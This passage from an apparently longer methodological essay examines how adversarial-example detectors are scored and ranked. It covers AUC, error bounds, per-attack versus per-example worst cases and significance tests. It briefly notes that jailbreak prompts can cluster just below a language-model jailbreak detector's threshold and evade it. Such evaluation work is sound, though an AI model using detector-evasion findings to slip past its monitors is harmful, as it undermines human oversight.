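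This reply shows that the AUC is a consistent measure, but not that it is a realistic one. For attack A, the expected error rate at a randomly chosen threshold is 25.8%, compared with 6.7% at the most accurate threshold. Even a perfect detector would have an expected error rate of 25%, because randomly chosen thresholds are often poor. Half of these thresholds also come from the attack's own scores, so comparing attacks A and B again involves different thresholds for each.

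Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*, accept part of this point and limit the objection to cases where the operator minimizes the loss for each cost. They credit J. Hilden with making the objection in 1991. They still consider the AUC unsuitable for most classification problems because its usual interpretation involves a pair of inputs, one known to come from each class, whereas real inputs usually arrive one at a time and unlabelled.

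Flach and colleagues are also unconvinced by the H measure. They show that it is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and argue that its default weights are no less arbitrary than uniform ones. H also depends on the share of inputs that are adversarial. Hand considers this dependence necessary in a measure of loss, but the share is rarely known for a detector.

A simpler interpretation suits detectors better. The AUC is the average height of the ROC curve:

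AUC = ∫₀¹ ROC(u) du.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the mean TPR for an operator whose FPR limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. For a given detector, the threshold at each limit depends only on the scores of clean inputs, so the AUC averages over the same thresholds with the same weights for every attack. It also covers the same range of FPR limits for every detector.

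With this interpretation, the AUC is consistent across attacks and detectors, but few operators would need to know what it measures, because half of the weight goes to FPR limits above 50% and only 1% goes to limits below 1%. The partial AUC has the same interpretation but covers only the limits that someone might accept.

### From a ROC curve to a bound on errors

The robust error is the share of inputs on which the classifier and detector fail as a combined system. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) counts the system as successful on an input only if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either flags or correctly labels every perturbed version the attacker could make.

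A failure requires at least one of three events:

- The classifier mislabels the clean input, which happens at the clean error rate.
- The detector flags the clean input, which happens at the FPR.
- An adversarial version fools the classifier and escapes detection, which happens at most at the false-negative rate, FNR = 1 − TPR.

The chance that at least one event occurs cannot exceed the sum of their chances, so

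robust error ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

The FPR, FNR and clean error must all describe the same system at one threshold. In one of Tramèr's examples, a CIFAR-10 detector had an FPR of at most 20%, an FNR of at most 19% and a clean error of 5%. These add up to a robust error of at most 44%, so robust accuracy is at least 56%. The bound is pessimistic because it counts an input twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels the clean version and the detector also flags it.

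The bound also assumes that the FNR covers the strongest attack in the threat model. An FNR measured on one fixed attack bounds only the failures that attack causes. Tramèr nevertheless treats published results on fixed attacks as approximations of the worst case, to work out what the papers' robustness claims would imply.

### Why an AUC is not enough

Tramèr left out detectors for which papers reported only an AUC, because he could not derive a useful bound from it. The AUC doesn't give the FPR and FNR at any threshold, and it restricts them only loosely. The curve never falls, so its height up to an FPR of u is at most TPR(u), and beyond u it is at most 1. The area is therefore at most u · TPR(u) + 1 − u, which gives

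TPR(u) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/u.

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can have a TPR of zero at 1% FPR. This happens if all the adversarial scores fall just below the top 1% of clean scores. The SAA jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC* similarly clustered just below MTK's threshold.

An AUC does guarantee that some threshold achieves

FPR + FNR ≤ √(2(1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.95 guarantees only that the false positive and false negative rates add up to at most 32% at some threshold, before adding the clean error. If their sum were larger at every threshold, the ROC curve would be too close to the diagonal to have that area under it. The AUC also doesn't determine which threshold that is. A single pair of published rates, such as the TPR at 1% FPR, is enough to calculate Tramèr's bound at the threshold where they were measured.

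Kalaria and colleagues applied the bound to their own detector. On CIFAR-10, where their classifier had a clean error of 8.9%, they obtained these results:

| Attack | AUC | Bound on the error from this attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.91 | 38% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.86 | 47% |
| PGD | 0.78 | 59% |
| DeepFool | 0.75 | 61% |
| FGSM, L2 | 0.63 | 79% |

Each of the five figures uses the threshold that minimizes the bound for that attack, so an operator can't expect to achieve all five with one setting. In the two-attack example, the same procedure gives a sum of FPR and FNR of 13% for attack A and 62% for attack B. With a common threshold of 1.645, the sums are 14% and 79%.

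The bound of 79% for the L2 version of FGSM is also far too loose. That attack left the classifier wrong on only 34.2% of images, so even with no detector the error would be at most 34.2% + 8.9% = 43.1%. The bound is loose because it applies the FNR, which is measured only on successful examples, as though the attack had succeeded on every image. An evaluator who knows the success rate can replace the FNR with the undetected success rate, measured on images the classifier originally got right. The bound then becomes FPR + undetected success rate + clean error, and a weak attack no longer makes the system look worse than a strong one does.

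## Combining several attacks into a ranking of detectors

A comparison across several attacks gives each detector several numbers, and the evaluator needs a rule for turning them into a ranking. The choice of rule can decide which detector comes first. The first table of AUCs, from the CIFAR-10 tests of Granese and colleagues, has four columns: L1 attacks, L2 attacks, L∞ attacks, and shifts and rotations. Treating each column as one attack gives these results:

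| Rule | NSS | KD-BU | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 75.4 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 65.3 |
| Columns won | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Lowest AUC | 67.4 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 62.7 | 49.8 |

Feature squeezing has the highest mean and the top score in the most columns. LID doesn't have the top score in any column, but it has the best mean rank and the highest minimum.

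### Mean AUC and the pooled curve

Averaging the AUCs gives every attack the same weight. Pooling the adversarial examples from all attacks into one curve also averages the attack AUCs, but weights each attack by its number of examples.

To prove this, suppose there are M clean inputs with scores c_j, and n_a examples from attack a with scores s_ai. Let h(s, c) be 1 if s > c, 1/2 if s = c, and 0 if s < c. The AUC for attack a is the average of h over all pairs:

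AUC_a = (1 / (n_a M)) Σ_i Σ_j h(s_ai, c_j).

The double sum for attack a is therefore n_a · M · AUC_a. The pooled curve compares all n = Σ_a n_a adversarial examples with the same M clean inputs, so

AUC_pooled = (1 / (nM)) Σ_a Σ_i Σ_j h(s_ai, c_j) = Σ_a (n_a / n) · AUC_a.

The proof requires one scoring function and one clean set, so it doesn't cover detectors refitted for each attack.

Weighting each attack by n_a / n assumes that attacks occur in the same proportions as in the pool. Listing an attack twice doubles its weight relative to the others, and leaving it out sets its weight to zero. If the pool contains only successful examples, attacks that often fail get less weight. In the earlier invented case, attack A had 1,000 successful examples and attack B had 134, so A would get 88% of the weight.

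When each attack contributes the same number of examples, the pooled AUC equals the plain mean of the per-attack AUCs. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which tests a detector against attacks designed to evade it, keeps 1,000 successful examples for each evaluation, so pooling these examples would weight every attack equally.

The same identity holds for the TPR at a fixed FPR and for the partial AUC, because the pooled curve is a weighted average of the separate curves at every FPR. It does not hold for the FPR at 95% TPR. In the two-attack example, that FPR is 8.8% for attack A and 74% for attack B, an average of 41%, but it is 61% for an equal mix of the two attacks.

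### The list of attacks as an assumed mix

Granese and colleagues' four attack objectives, here abbreviated to ACE (cross-entropy), KL, FR and Gini, give these average AUCs for two detectors under the L1 norm:

| Detector | ACE | KL | FR | Gini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 88.0 |
| LID | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 88.9 | 74.3 |

Feature squeezing leads by almost 14 points on average. But ACE, KL and FR all reward moving the classifier's output away from the correct or original answer, and each detector's AUCs on the three differ by at most half a point. The list therefore contains one kind of attack three times and another kind once.

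Suppose a share w of the attacks in the list are Gini-type, and the AUCs for each kind of attack are like those in the table. The mean AUC is then 92.9 − 19.4w for feature squeezing and 69.4 + 19.5w for LID, so LID leads once w exceeds about 60%. With one attack of each kind, feature squeezing leads by 83.2 to 79.1, but with two Gini-type attacks for every attack of the other kind, LID leads by 82.4 to 80.0.

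These results don't show how often real attackers would use either kind of attack. An evaluator who reports a mean can at least report the mix of attacks at which the detectors' order changes. If one detector leads by d₁ points on the first kind and trails by d₂ points on the second, the order changes when the second kind makes up d₁ / (d₁ + d₂) of the list. Here that share is 23.5 / (23.5 + 15.4), or 60%.

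### Counting wins

Counting the attacks on which a detector comes first has the same problem with similar attacks, and it also ignores the size of each lead. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) compares three detectors on eight attacks and recommends the Fusion Model, partly because it has the highest accuracy on most of them. Seven of the attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD and four other variants of FGSM. The Fusion Model's accuracy is about 99.87% on each of these, so six of the seven results add little information.

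On the eighth attack, TIPIM, the Fusion Model beats the second-placed detector by 99.795% to 99.767%. This 0.028-point win counts as much as a 20-point win would, even if a new sample of test images could reverse it.

Comparing detectors in pairs, by the number of attacks on which each does better, may not produce a ranking. Suppose three detectors rank, from best to worst, D1, D2, D3 on one attack, D2, D3, D1 on another, and D3, D1, D2 on a third. Then D1 beats D2, D2 beats D3, and D3 beats D1, each on two of the three attacks.

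### Mean rank

A mean rank uses every detector's position on every attack, but the order of two detectors can then depend on which others take part. Suppose D1 beats D2 on three of five attacks. Their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so D1 leads. The evaluator then adds D3, which comes last on the three attacks that D1 wins and between D2 and D1 on the other two:

| Detector | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Mean rank |
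|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| D2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

D2 now leads, although no score of D1 or D2 has changed. Adding a mediocre detector to a comparison can therefore change the winner.

LID's lead in mean rank in the opening table has the same cause. Without the two lowest-ranked detectors, KD-BU and MagNet, LID comes second in every column, while NSS and feature squeezing each come first twice and third twice, so all three have a mean rank of 2.

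Ranks also discard the size of each gap. *USAD* (2026) measures how often a detector correctly flags a batch of 50 images as adversarial. In one test, the USAD detector has a detection rate of 1.000 for all five attacks and all four target models, and another method, VD, never falls below 0.993. On one attack, the rate of a third method, SAMMD, falls from 0.995 to below 0.4 when the target model changes. A mean rank would treat a gap of 0.001 between neighbouring detectors the same as a gap of 0.6.

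### The worst attack

Another rule ranks detectors by their lowest AUC on any attack. By the pooling identity, no mix of the listed attacks can have a pooled AUC below that minimum. The rule therefore doesn't require assuming a mix, and listing an attack twice doesn't change the ranking. On the four L1 objectives, feature squeezing ranks above LID, with a lowest AUC of 73.5 compared with 69.1.

The drawback is that one unusual attack can decide the ranking even if it does little harm, like the L2 version of FGSM in the tests of Kalaria and colleagues. An evaluator with a common threshold can instead compare detectors by the highest rate at which any attack succeeds undetected, which accounts for how often the attack works.

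*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) uses a worst-attack rule for a related task, detecting harmful text, which attackers alter to evade the detectors. Four attacks evaded the proposed ensemble of detectors at rates of 12.08%, 15.22%, 14.95% and, in the worst case, 19.68%. The best competing ensemble had a worst-case rate of 24.43%.

These figures are for an attacker who uses the same attack on every text. An attacker who tries all four on each text and keeps any version that works could succeed more often. If the four attacks started from the same texts, at least one would evade the proposed ensemble on between 19.68% and 61.93% of texts, depending on how often they succeed on the same texts.

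### Requiring the detector to catch every attack

A stricter rule, the per-example worst case, credits the detector on an image only if it flags every successful attack on that image. Suppose k attacks all succeed on the same images, and the detector uses one threshold. The joint TPR, which is the share of images on which it flags all k examples, then satisfies

1 − Σ_a (1 − TPR_a) ≤ TPR_joint ≤ min_a TPR_a.

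The joint TPR can't exceed the lowest TPR on any single attack, because an image counts only if the detector catches its adversarial examples from every attack. The two are equal if every image missed on some attack is also missed on the attack with the lowest TPR. The joint TPR is at least one minus the sum of the miss rates on the individual attacks, because the number of images with at least one miss can't exceed the total number of misses. It equals this lower bound if the detector never misses two attacks on the same image. If the formula gives a negative number, the lower bound is zero.

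Suppose two detectors each flag 80 of 100 examples from attack A and 80 of 100 from attack B. One detector misses the same 20 images both times, so its joint TPR is 80%. The other misses a different 20 each time, so its joint TPR is 60%. The two detectors have the same TPR on each attack at this threshold, and could at every other threshold too.

Each image's joint score is the lowest score of any successful adversarial example made from it. The joint AUC is the chance that an image's joint score exceeds the score of a random clean input.

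### How MEAD works

Granese and colleagues built their evaluation framework, MEAD, around this rule. For each combination of norm and perturbation budget, they attack every test image in several ways and apply the rule at every threshold, which gives one ROC curve. An image counts as a true positive if the detector meets the rule on it, and as a false negative otherwise.

Under the L1 norm, the attacks on each image are four versions of PGD, one for each objective. Under the L∞ norm, FGSM, BIM and PGD each use all four objectives, which makes 12 attacks. Some budgets include a thirteenth, such as Square Attack, which searches randomly for a perturbation and needs only the classifier's outputs.

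The paper's formula for true positives differs from its description in words. Read literally, the formula requires every attack to fool the classifier. An image on which one attack fails therefore can't count as a true positive, even if the detector flags all the other attacks, but it can still count as a false negative if the detector misses one of them.

The published results must follow the description in words. Under the formula, the joint TPR could never exceed the TPR for the Gini attack, because every joint true positive would also be a true positive in the Gini test, and every false negative in the Gini test would also be a joint false negative. But feature squeezing's average joint AUC under the L1 norm is higher than its Gini AUC. Anyone who reimplements MEAD should therefore discard failed attacks image by image.

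### What MEAD found

The table compares each detector's lowest average AUC on any single objective with its average joint AUC on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm.

| Detector | Lowest single-objective AUC | Joint AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.1 | 62.9 |
| KD-BU | 69.8 | 50.9 |
| LID | 69.1 | 50.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| MagNet | 49.1 | 49.6 |

KD-BU looks mediocre but usable against each objective separately, with AUCs from 69.8% to 74.3%. When it has to catch all the successful attacks on an image, it does about as well as chance. LID's performance drops almost as much. Both detectors must often miss different objectives on different images. Separate ROC curves can't show this because they don't record which images the detector missed. Evaluators can preserve this information by publishing each example's score with an identifier for its original image.

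The success filter described earlier makes the small increases for feature squeezing and MagNet possible. Granese and colleagues note that MagNet's joint results are usually close to its results on the worst objective. They suggest that if MagNet detects the example from that objective, it tends to detect the others too.

### More attacks and lower scores

On a fixed set of images, adding an attack can lower the joint TPR but never raise it. If a detector misses 10% of the examples from each attack, and the misses are independent, it catches the examples from every attack on 66% of images with four attacks and on 28% with 12. If it always misses the same images, the joint TPR stays at 90%.

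A paper that uses more attacks may therefore report a worse joint AUC for the same detector. Granese and colleagues use this to explain why L∞ attacks seem hardest to detect in MEAD. Joint AUCs are comparable only if the detectors were tested with the same attacks on the same images.

Adding an exact copy of an attack can change a detector's mean score and its count of wins, but not its joint score, because the copy adds no new misses. Random restarts, however, can lower the joint score, because each restart may produce a slightly different image and give the attacker another chance to evade the detector.

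### The averages inside MEAD

MEAD applies the joint rule within each norm and budget, but Granese and colleagues then average the results, first over the settings in each of four groups (L1, L2, L∞, and shifts and rotations) and then over the groups. On CIFAR-10, the final AUCs are 71.8% for NSS, 66.4% for feature squeezing, 64.6% for MagNet, 64.0% for LID and 53.0% for KD-BU. On MNIST, MagNet comes first with 93.4%, ahead of NSS with 90.7%.

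The four groups have equal weight, so the single setting for shifts and rotations counts as much as the ten L2 settings together. NSS has an AUC of 88.5% on shifts and rotations, compared with 62.7% for feature squeezing. Without that group, feature squeezing would lead NSS by 67.7% to 66.3%.

The final average also doesn't show that NSS fails at an L∞ budget of 0.125, where its joint AUC is 9.4%, the lowest of any detector in any CIFAR-10 setting. Feature squeezing's lowest joint AUC is 46.5%. Ranking the detectors by their worst setting would therefore put feature squeezing first and NSS last.

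It makes sense to keep norms and budgets separate when they belong to different threat models, since an average over different attackers has no clear meaning without an estimate of how common each one is. But if one attacker may use any of these norms and budgets, the joint rule should cover them all together.

### A detector built for the joint test

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) designed a detector for this rule in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*. It combines four small neural networks that use only the classifier's logits, the class scores from which the classifier calculates its probabilities. Each network estimates the probability that an input is adversarial and was trained on PGD examples made with a different objective.

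For every input, the combined detector outputs the probability that minimizes the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence from any of the four estimates. Because an input is either adversarial or clean, the result depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give a score of 0.5, while their average is 0.3. A single network that gives a high estimate therefore has more influence than it would in an average.

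On CIFAR-10 the combined detector had a higher joint AUC than NSS in 19 of 24 settings and trailed by at most 5.8 points in the other five. Its lowest AUC was 53.4%, compared with 9.4% for NSS, so it ranks ahead of NSS by mean AUC, number of wins, mean rank and worst setting. The comparison isn't entirely even, because NSS was trained on perturbations of 0.03125 and the four networks on perturbations of 0.125.

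The largest gain, 79.5 points, came at the L∞ budget of 0.125. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues emphasize that the detector faced 13 simultaneous attacks there, but the number of attacks is probably not the main reason for the gain. NSS scored 96.0% and 97.3% against 12 attacks at the next lower and higher budgets, and in the MEAD tests its AUC at 0.125 was 9.4% even when the gradient attacks used only one objective. The low results at 0.125 all include Square Attack, which was not used at the neighbouring budgets.

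### The case for per-example reporting

Carlini and colleagues recommended per-example results for all defences against adversarial examples, not only detectors. Let r(x, a) be 1 if the defence withstands attack a on input x, and 0 if it fails. For a classifier with a detector, withstanding an attack means either flagging the altered input or classifying it correctly. The two ways of reporting the worst case are

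per example: mean over x of [min over a of r(x, a)],

per attack: min over a of [mean over x of r(x, a)].

The per-example figure is never higher, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each input. If x ranges over all attacked inputs, one minus the per-example figure is the undetected success rate of an attacker who can choose among all the attacks.

Carlini and colleagues argue that per-example reporting also avoids inconclusive comparisons in which one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. Such comparisons are even less useful if one attack is weak. Per-example results let the evaluator compare the defences against the best attack on each input, provided both face the same threat model.

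They concede that the worst single attack often gives nearly the same result as the per-example rule. In the MEAD tests, however, the two AUCs differ by more than 18 points for KD-BU and LID. This may be because these attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. Their examples would then evade a detector partly by chance, so different attacks can evade it on different images.

### Averages in DEEPSEC

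Carlini criticises DEEPSEC for judging defences by their average result across attacks instead of their result against the most effective attack. DEEPSEC highlighted a defence called NAT as the best on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average. Other researchers' attacks had shown that NAT was less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues under every distortion measure. Averaging may not be the only cause of this error, since DEEPSEC also implemented that adversarial training incorrectly.

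Carlini's second objection is to averaging over different threat models. He explains that a robustness of 60% in DEEPSEC would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (L∞ with probability 50%, L2 with 45% and L0 with 5%) and then a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way, so Carlini considers the average uninformative.

His interpretation applies to any mean AUC. By the pooling identity, the mean measures how well a detector performs when attackers choose attacks in the same proportions as the evaluator's list. Those proportions usually reflect which attacks were easy to run.

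### When an average makes sense

An average over attacks can be appropriate when no opponent is picking the most damaging one. For example, a service may face many people who use published tools without testing them against its detector. If 95% of past attacks resembled attack A and 5% resembled attack B, the detector in the two-attack example should catch about 88% of attacks at a threshold of 1.645. This average is the best prediction of the detection rate as long as the proportions don't change. If everyone switches to attack B, the rate falls to 26%.

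The per-example rule also assumes that the attacker knows which version of an image will evade the detector, or can submit several without being blocked. This is because the rule counts an attacker who can make 12 versions as successful if any one of them evades the detector. An attacker who gets one attempt and learns nothing about the detector has to choose a version in advance, so the worst single attack may be a better guide to the risk.

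A worst-case score can also fail to distinguish between weak detectors. KD-BU, LID and MagNet have joint AUCs of 50.9%, 50.8% and 49.6% on the L1 attacks, so their order means little. Their mean AUCs over the four objectives are 71.0%, 74.3% and 49.7%, so KD-BU and LID detect something that MagNet does not. This difference matters to a researcher trying to improve a detector, even if none of the three is safe to use.

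Carlini and colleagues agree that a study's purpose should determine its method. Besides security, they mention testing behaviour in rare, unforeseen conditions and comparing machines with people. But they argue that all three require estimating the greatest vulnerability, and therefore a thorough attacker. On that view, an average could supplement a worst-case result but not replace it.

### Rules in recent papers

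In 2022, Granese and colleagues wrote that detectors had no equivalent of RobustBench, a standard benchmark for classifiers trained to resist attacks. Several papers from 2026 report results for each attack separately, without combining them into one score.

*Learning to Verify* gives a detection rate for each attack at a threshold calibrated to an FPR of 5%. Three of its four attacks use the L∞ norm and produce similar detection rates, while results on the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack vary more between datasets. A plain average would give L∞ attacks three quarters of the weight.

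*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports two sets of AUCs. The first comes from testing the detector separately on each attack it was built to catch. The second comes from training it on PGD and testing it, without retraining, on the Carlini-Wagner attack, AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks) and two others. The mean of the second set measures how well one PGD-trained detector performs on an equal mix of attacks it wasn't trained on. If the first set used a different detector for each attack, its mean doesn't measure the performance of any single detector.

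*NeuroTrace* (2026) includes a test that better suits an operator who expects several known attacks. The researchers train one detector on a mixture of attacks and then test it on each attack separately. They avoid calling the detector "attack-agnostic" because its training data included examples of every attack in the test.

If a table has a column for each attack and the columns share a clean set, readers can calculate a mean for any mix of the attacks or find the worst attack. They can't calculate the per-example worst case, because that requires the detector's decision on every attacked version of each image.

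## Measuring the uncertainty of a comparison

A different set of test images would change every detection rate a little, and small changes can reverse a ranking. An evaluator who compares detectors at a fixed FPR has to consider the threshold first, because any error in it affects the TPR on every attack.

### Error in the threshold

If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 clean inputs, the measured FPR is 1%, but the exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the earlier two-attack example with normally distributed scores.

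| True FPR | Threshold | TPR on attack A | TPR on attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48% | 2.59 | 66% | 6% |
| 1.00% | 2.33 | 75% | 9% |
| 1.83% | 2.09 | 82% | 14% |

An ordinary confidence interval for the TPR leaves out the error in the threshold. If the evaluator has 1,000 examples from attack A and treats the threshold as exact, the interval around a measured TPR of 75% runs only from 72% to 78%.

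An error in a shared threshold moves the TPR for every attack in the same direction, so averaging the TPR over ten attacks doesn't remove the error. For example, if the threshold is too high for an FPR of 1%, the detector catches fewer examples from every attack.

The precision of the FPR depends mainly on the number of false alarms. With 100 false alarms among 10,000 clean inputs, the interval for the FPR narrows to 0.8–1.2%. The TPR ranges narrow to 72–77% on attack A and 8–11% on attack B.

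Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this effect on RLT, a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. For each subset size, they set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 100 random subsets of clean CIFAR-10 images, then measured the FPR on 5,000 other images.

| Calibration images | Mean FPR | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
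| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

The last standard deviation is probably too small, because the subsets seem to come from one pool of 5,000 images and so overlap heavily. Independent sets of 2,500 images should give a standard deviation of about 0.44 points.

Small calibration sets also introduce a bias. With 100 clean images and a 1% budget, the usual quantile is the 99th score, which only one calibration image exceeds. A new clean image is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the 101 scores, so it exceeds that threshold with probability 2/101, or about 2%. Yun and colleagues instead use the score at position

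k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in ascending order, where n is the number of calibration images. Here k is 100, and the expected FPR is 1/101. This rule keeps the average FPR over many calibration sets within the budget, but a single set can still exceed it. With 1,000 images and a 1% budget, about 46% of calibration sets would give an FPR above 1%.

### Many examples from one image

A test with 1,000 source images, ten attacks and five detectors can produce 10,000 adversarial examples and 50,000 detector scores for them, but it contains only 1,000 independent images. An image that is hard for a detector under one attack may also be hard under the others.

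Suppose a detector has the same TPR, p, on each of k attacks, and its decisions on any two attacked versions of an image have correlation ρ. With n images, the variance of its mean TPR is

(p(1 − p)/n) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

With 1,000 images, ten attacks and a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about as precise as a mean over 1,800 independent examples. An evaluator who treats all 10,000 examples as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.3.

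Testing detectors on the same images makes comparisons between them more precise. If a difficult set of images lowers the results of two detectors by similar amounts, the difference between them hardly changes. Suppose two AUCs each have a standard error of 1 point, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.63 points, compared with 1.41 for independent test sets. A gap of 1.5 points is therefore 2.4 standard errors with the same images and 1.1 with independent test sets. Two detectors can differ significantly even if their separate confidence intervals overlap.

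### DeLong's test

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the standard test for comparing two AUCs measured on the same images. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference between the AUCs by an estimate of its standard error. The test then compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

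To estimate the standard error, the evaluator calculates two sets of numbers for each detector:

- V_i is the share of clean inputs that adversarial example i outscores.
- W_j is the share of adversarial examples that outscore clean input j.

Ties count half. The mean of the V values and the mean of the W values both equal the AUC. With m adversarial examples and n clean inputs, the estimated variance is

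Var(AUC) = var(V)/m + var(W)/n.

In the ten-score example at the start, the V values are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, and the W values are 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Each set has a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.032, so the variance of the AUC is 0.0128 and its standard error is 0.113. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUC runs from 0.66 to 1.10. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the normal approximation fails with so few scores.

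For two detectors, the covariance has the same form, and the test statistic is

Cov = cov(V₁, V₂)/m + cov(W₁, W₂)/n,

z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2Cov).

The test assumes that both models are fixed, that their training data are independent of the test data, and that the test cases are independent draws from the intended population. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* sets out the three assumptions and notes that the test accounts for variation between test samples.

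DeLong's variance formula also assumes that the adversarial and clean inputs are separate samples, but evaluators usually attack the same images on which they count false alarms. If images with high clean scores also have high scores after the attack, the variation in the two sets of scores partly cancels when they are compared, and DeLong's standard error for a single AUC is too large. The standard error for the difference between two detectors' AUCs could be too large or too small. Attacking one half of the images and counting false alarms on the other half avoids the problem but leaves fewer images for each task.

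### A bootstrap that resamples images

DeLong's test covers AUCs, but not a TPR at a recalibrated threshold or a ranking by worst attack. For these, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing images:

1. Draw as many source images from the test set as it contains, with replacement. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn image, take the clean version, every attacked version, the record of which attacks succeeded, and every detector's scores. An image that appears twice brings all of these twice.
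3. Resample the calibration images in the same way, and use them to set a new threshold for each detector at the chosen FPR.
4. Recalculate the TPR for each attack, combine the TPRs by the chosen rule, and rank the detectors.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and record every result.

The third step includes the uncertainty in the threshold. If the evaluator omits it, the intervals describe detectors whose thresholds are exactly right.

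Using one list of images for all detectors preserves the pairing. *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025) describes the same procedure with 1,000 resamples and one list of patients for both models. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses DeLong's test for the AUC and a paired bootstrap for recall, another name for the TPR.

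The results might look like this invented comparison by lowest TPR on any attack:

| Detector | Lowest TPR | 95% interval | Share of resamples in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 71% | 66% to 76% | 78% |
| D2 | 69% | 64% to 74% | 21% |
| D3 | 65% | 60% to 70% | 1% |

The evaluator should also give an interval for each gap. If D1's lead over D2 has an interval of −3 to 7 points, the data are compatible with either a small advantage for D2 or a substantial one for D1.

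The share in the last column measures how stable the ranking is when the images change, not the probability that D1 is the better detector. Suppose D1 beats D2 in 79% of resamples. The pathology study's formula doubles the smaller share, 0.21, to obtain a p-value of 0.42. Two equally good detectors would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in about 42% of experiments.

The bootstrap also works poorly for quantities that depend on a few extreme scores. With 1,000 clean images and an FPR budget of 0.1%, the highest few scores determine the threshold. No resample can contain a higher score than the original set, and about 63% of resamples contain its highest score. An exact interval represents the uncertainty better. For one false alarm in 1,000 clean images, the exact 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

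Ranking detectors by their worst attack introduces a bias, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. For example, if a detector's true TPR is 80% on each of ten attacks, and each is measured on 100 examples with independent errors, the lowest measured TPR will average about 74%. Resampling adds noise and tends to lower this minimum further. The bias shrinks with more examples per attack and grows with the number of attacks.

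### Attack runs and training seeds

Resampling images does not measure how much the results would vary if the evaluator ran the attacks again. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's implementation of FGSM 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run attacked 1,000 images, sampling images at random would by itself give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. FGSM as Goodfellow and colleagues defined it has no random step, so the extra variation presumably comes from DEEPSEC's code or from the way it selects images.

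With a standard deviation of 6.8 points, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Carlini concludes that many of DEEPSEC's pairwise comparisons would not be significant. Those comparisons concern attack success, but the same applies to detection rates when an attack has random starts. The evaluator should run such attacks several times and calculate the detector's results for each run.

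Training can add as much uncertainty as the test images. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) compares image classifiers over six training seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. For one pair of models, DeLong's test on the six seeds combined gave z = −8.2 (p < 0.0001), but the 95% interval for the mean difference across seeds ran from −0.005 to 0.032, which includes zero.

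An operator who is choosing between two finished detectors needs DeLong's test, which compares the particular models that the researchers trained. Repeating the test for six seeds and combining the results doesn't make it a test of the training method. A researcher who claims that one method is better than another needs the interval across seeds, which is wide with only six seeds.

A single seed can also be unusually favourable. Tehabsim and colleagues tested the jailbreak detector MTK with 50 random seeds on each of four language models. The released seed ranked first by mean AUC on three models and second on the fourth. A seed chosen without looking at the results would rank in the top two on a given model about once in 25 times. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer how the developers chose the seeds. On Mistral, the released seed caught 100% of SAA prompts at a 5% budget, while the median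 over the 50 seeds was 30.3%.

Standard deviations over runs leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test images if every run uses the same ones. In Yun and colleagues' results for FGSM on ImageNet, RLT has an AUC of 97.60% and a competing detector, BEYOND, has 97.59%, with standard deviations over five runs of 0.048 and 0.04 points. RLT's lead of 0.01 points is smaller than either standard deviation. The choice of test images probably adds much more uncertainty. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images and normally distributed scores of equal spread, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The paper is right that RLT has the highest AUC for this attack and dataset, but the lead is too small to be a reason to prefer it.

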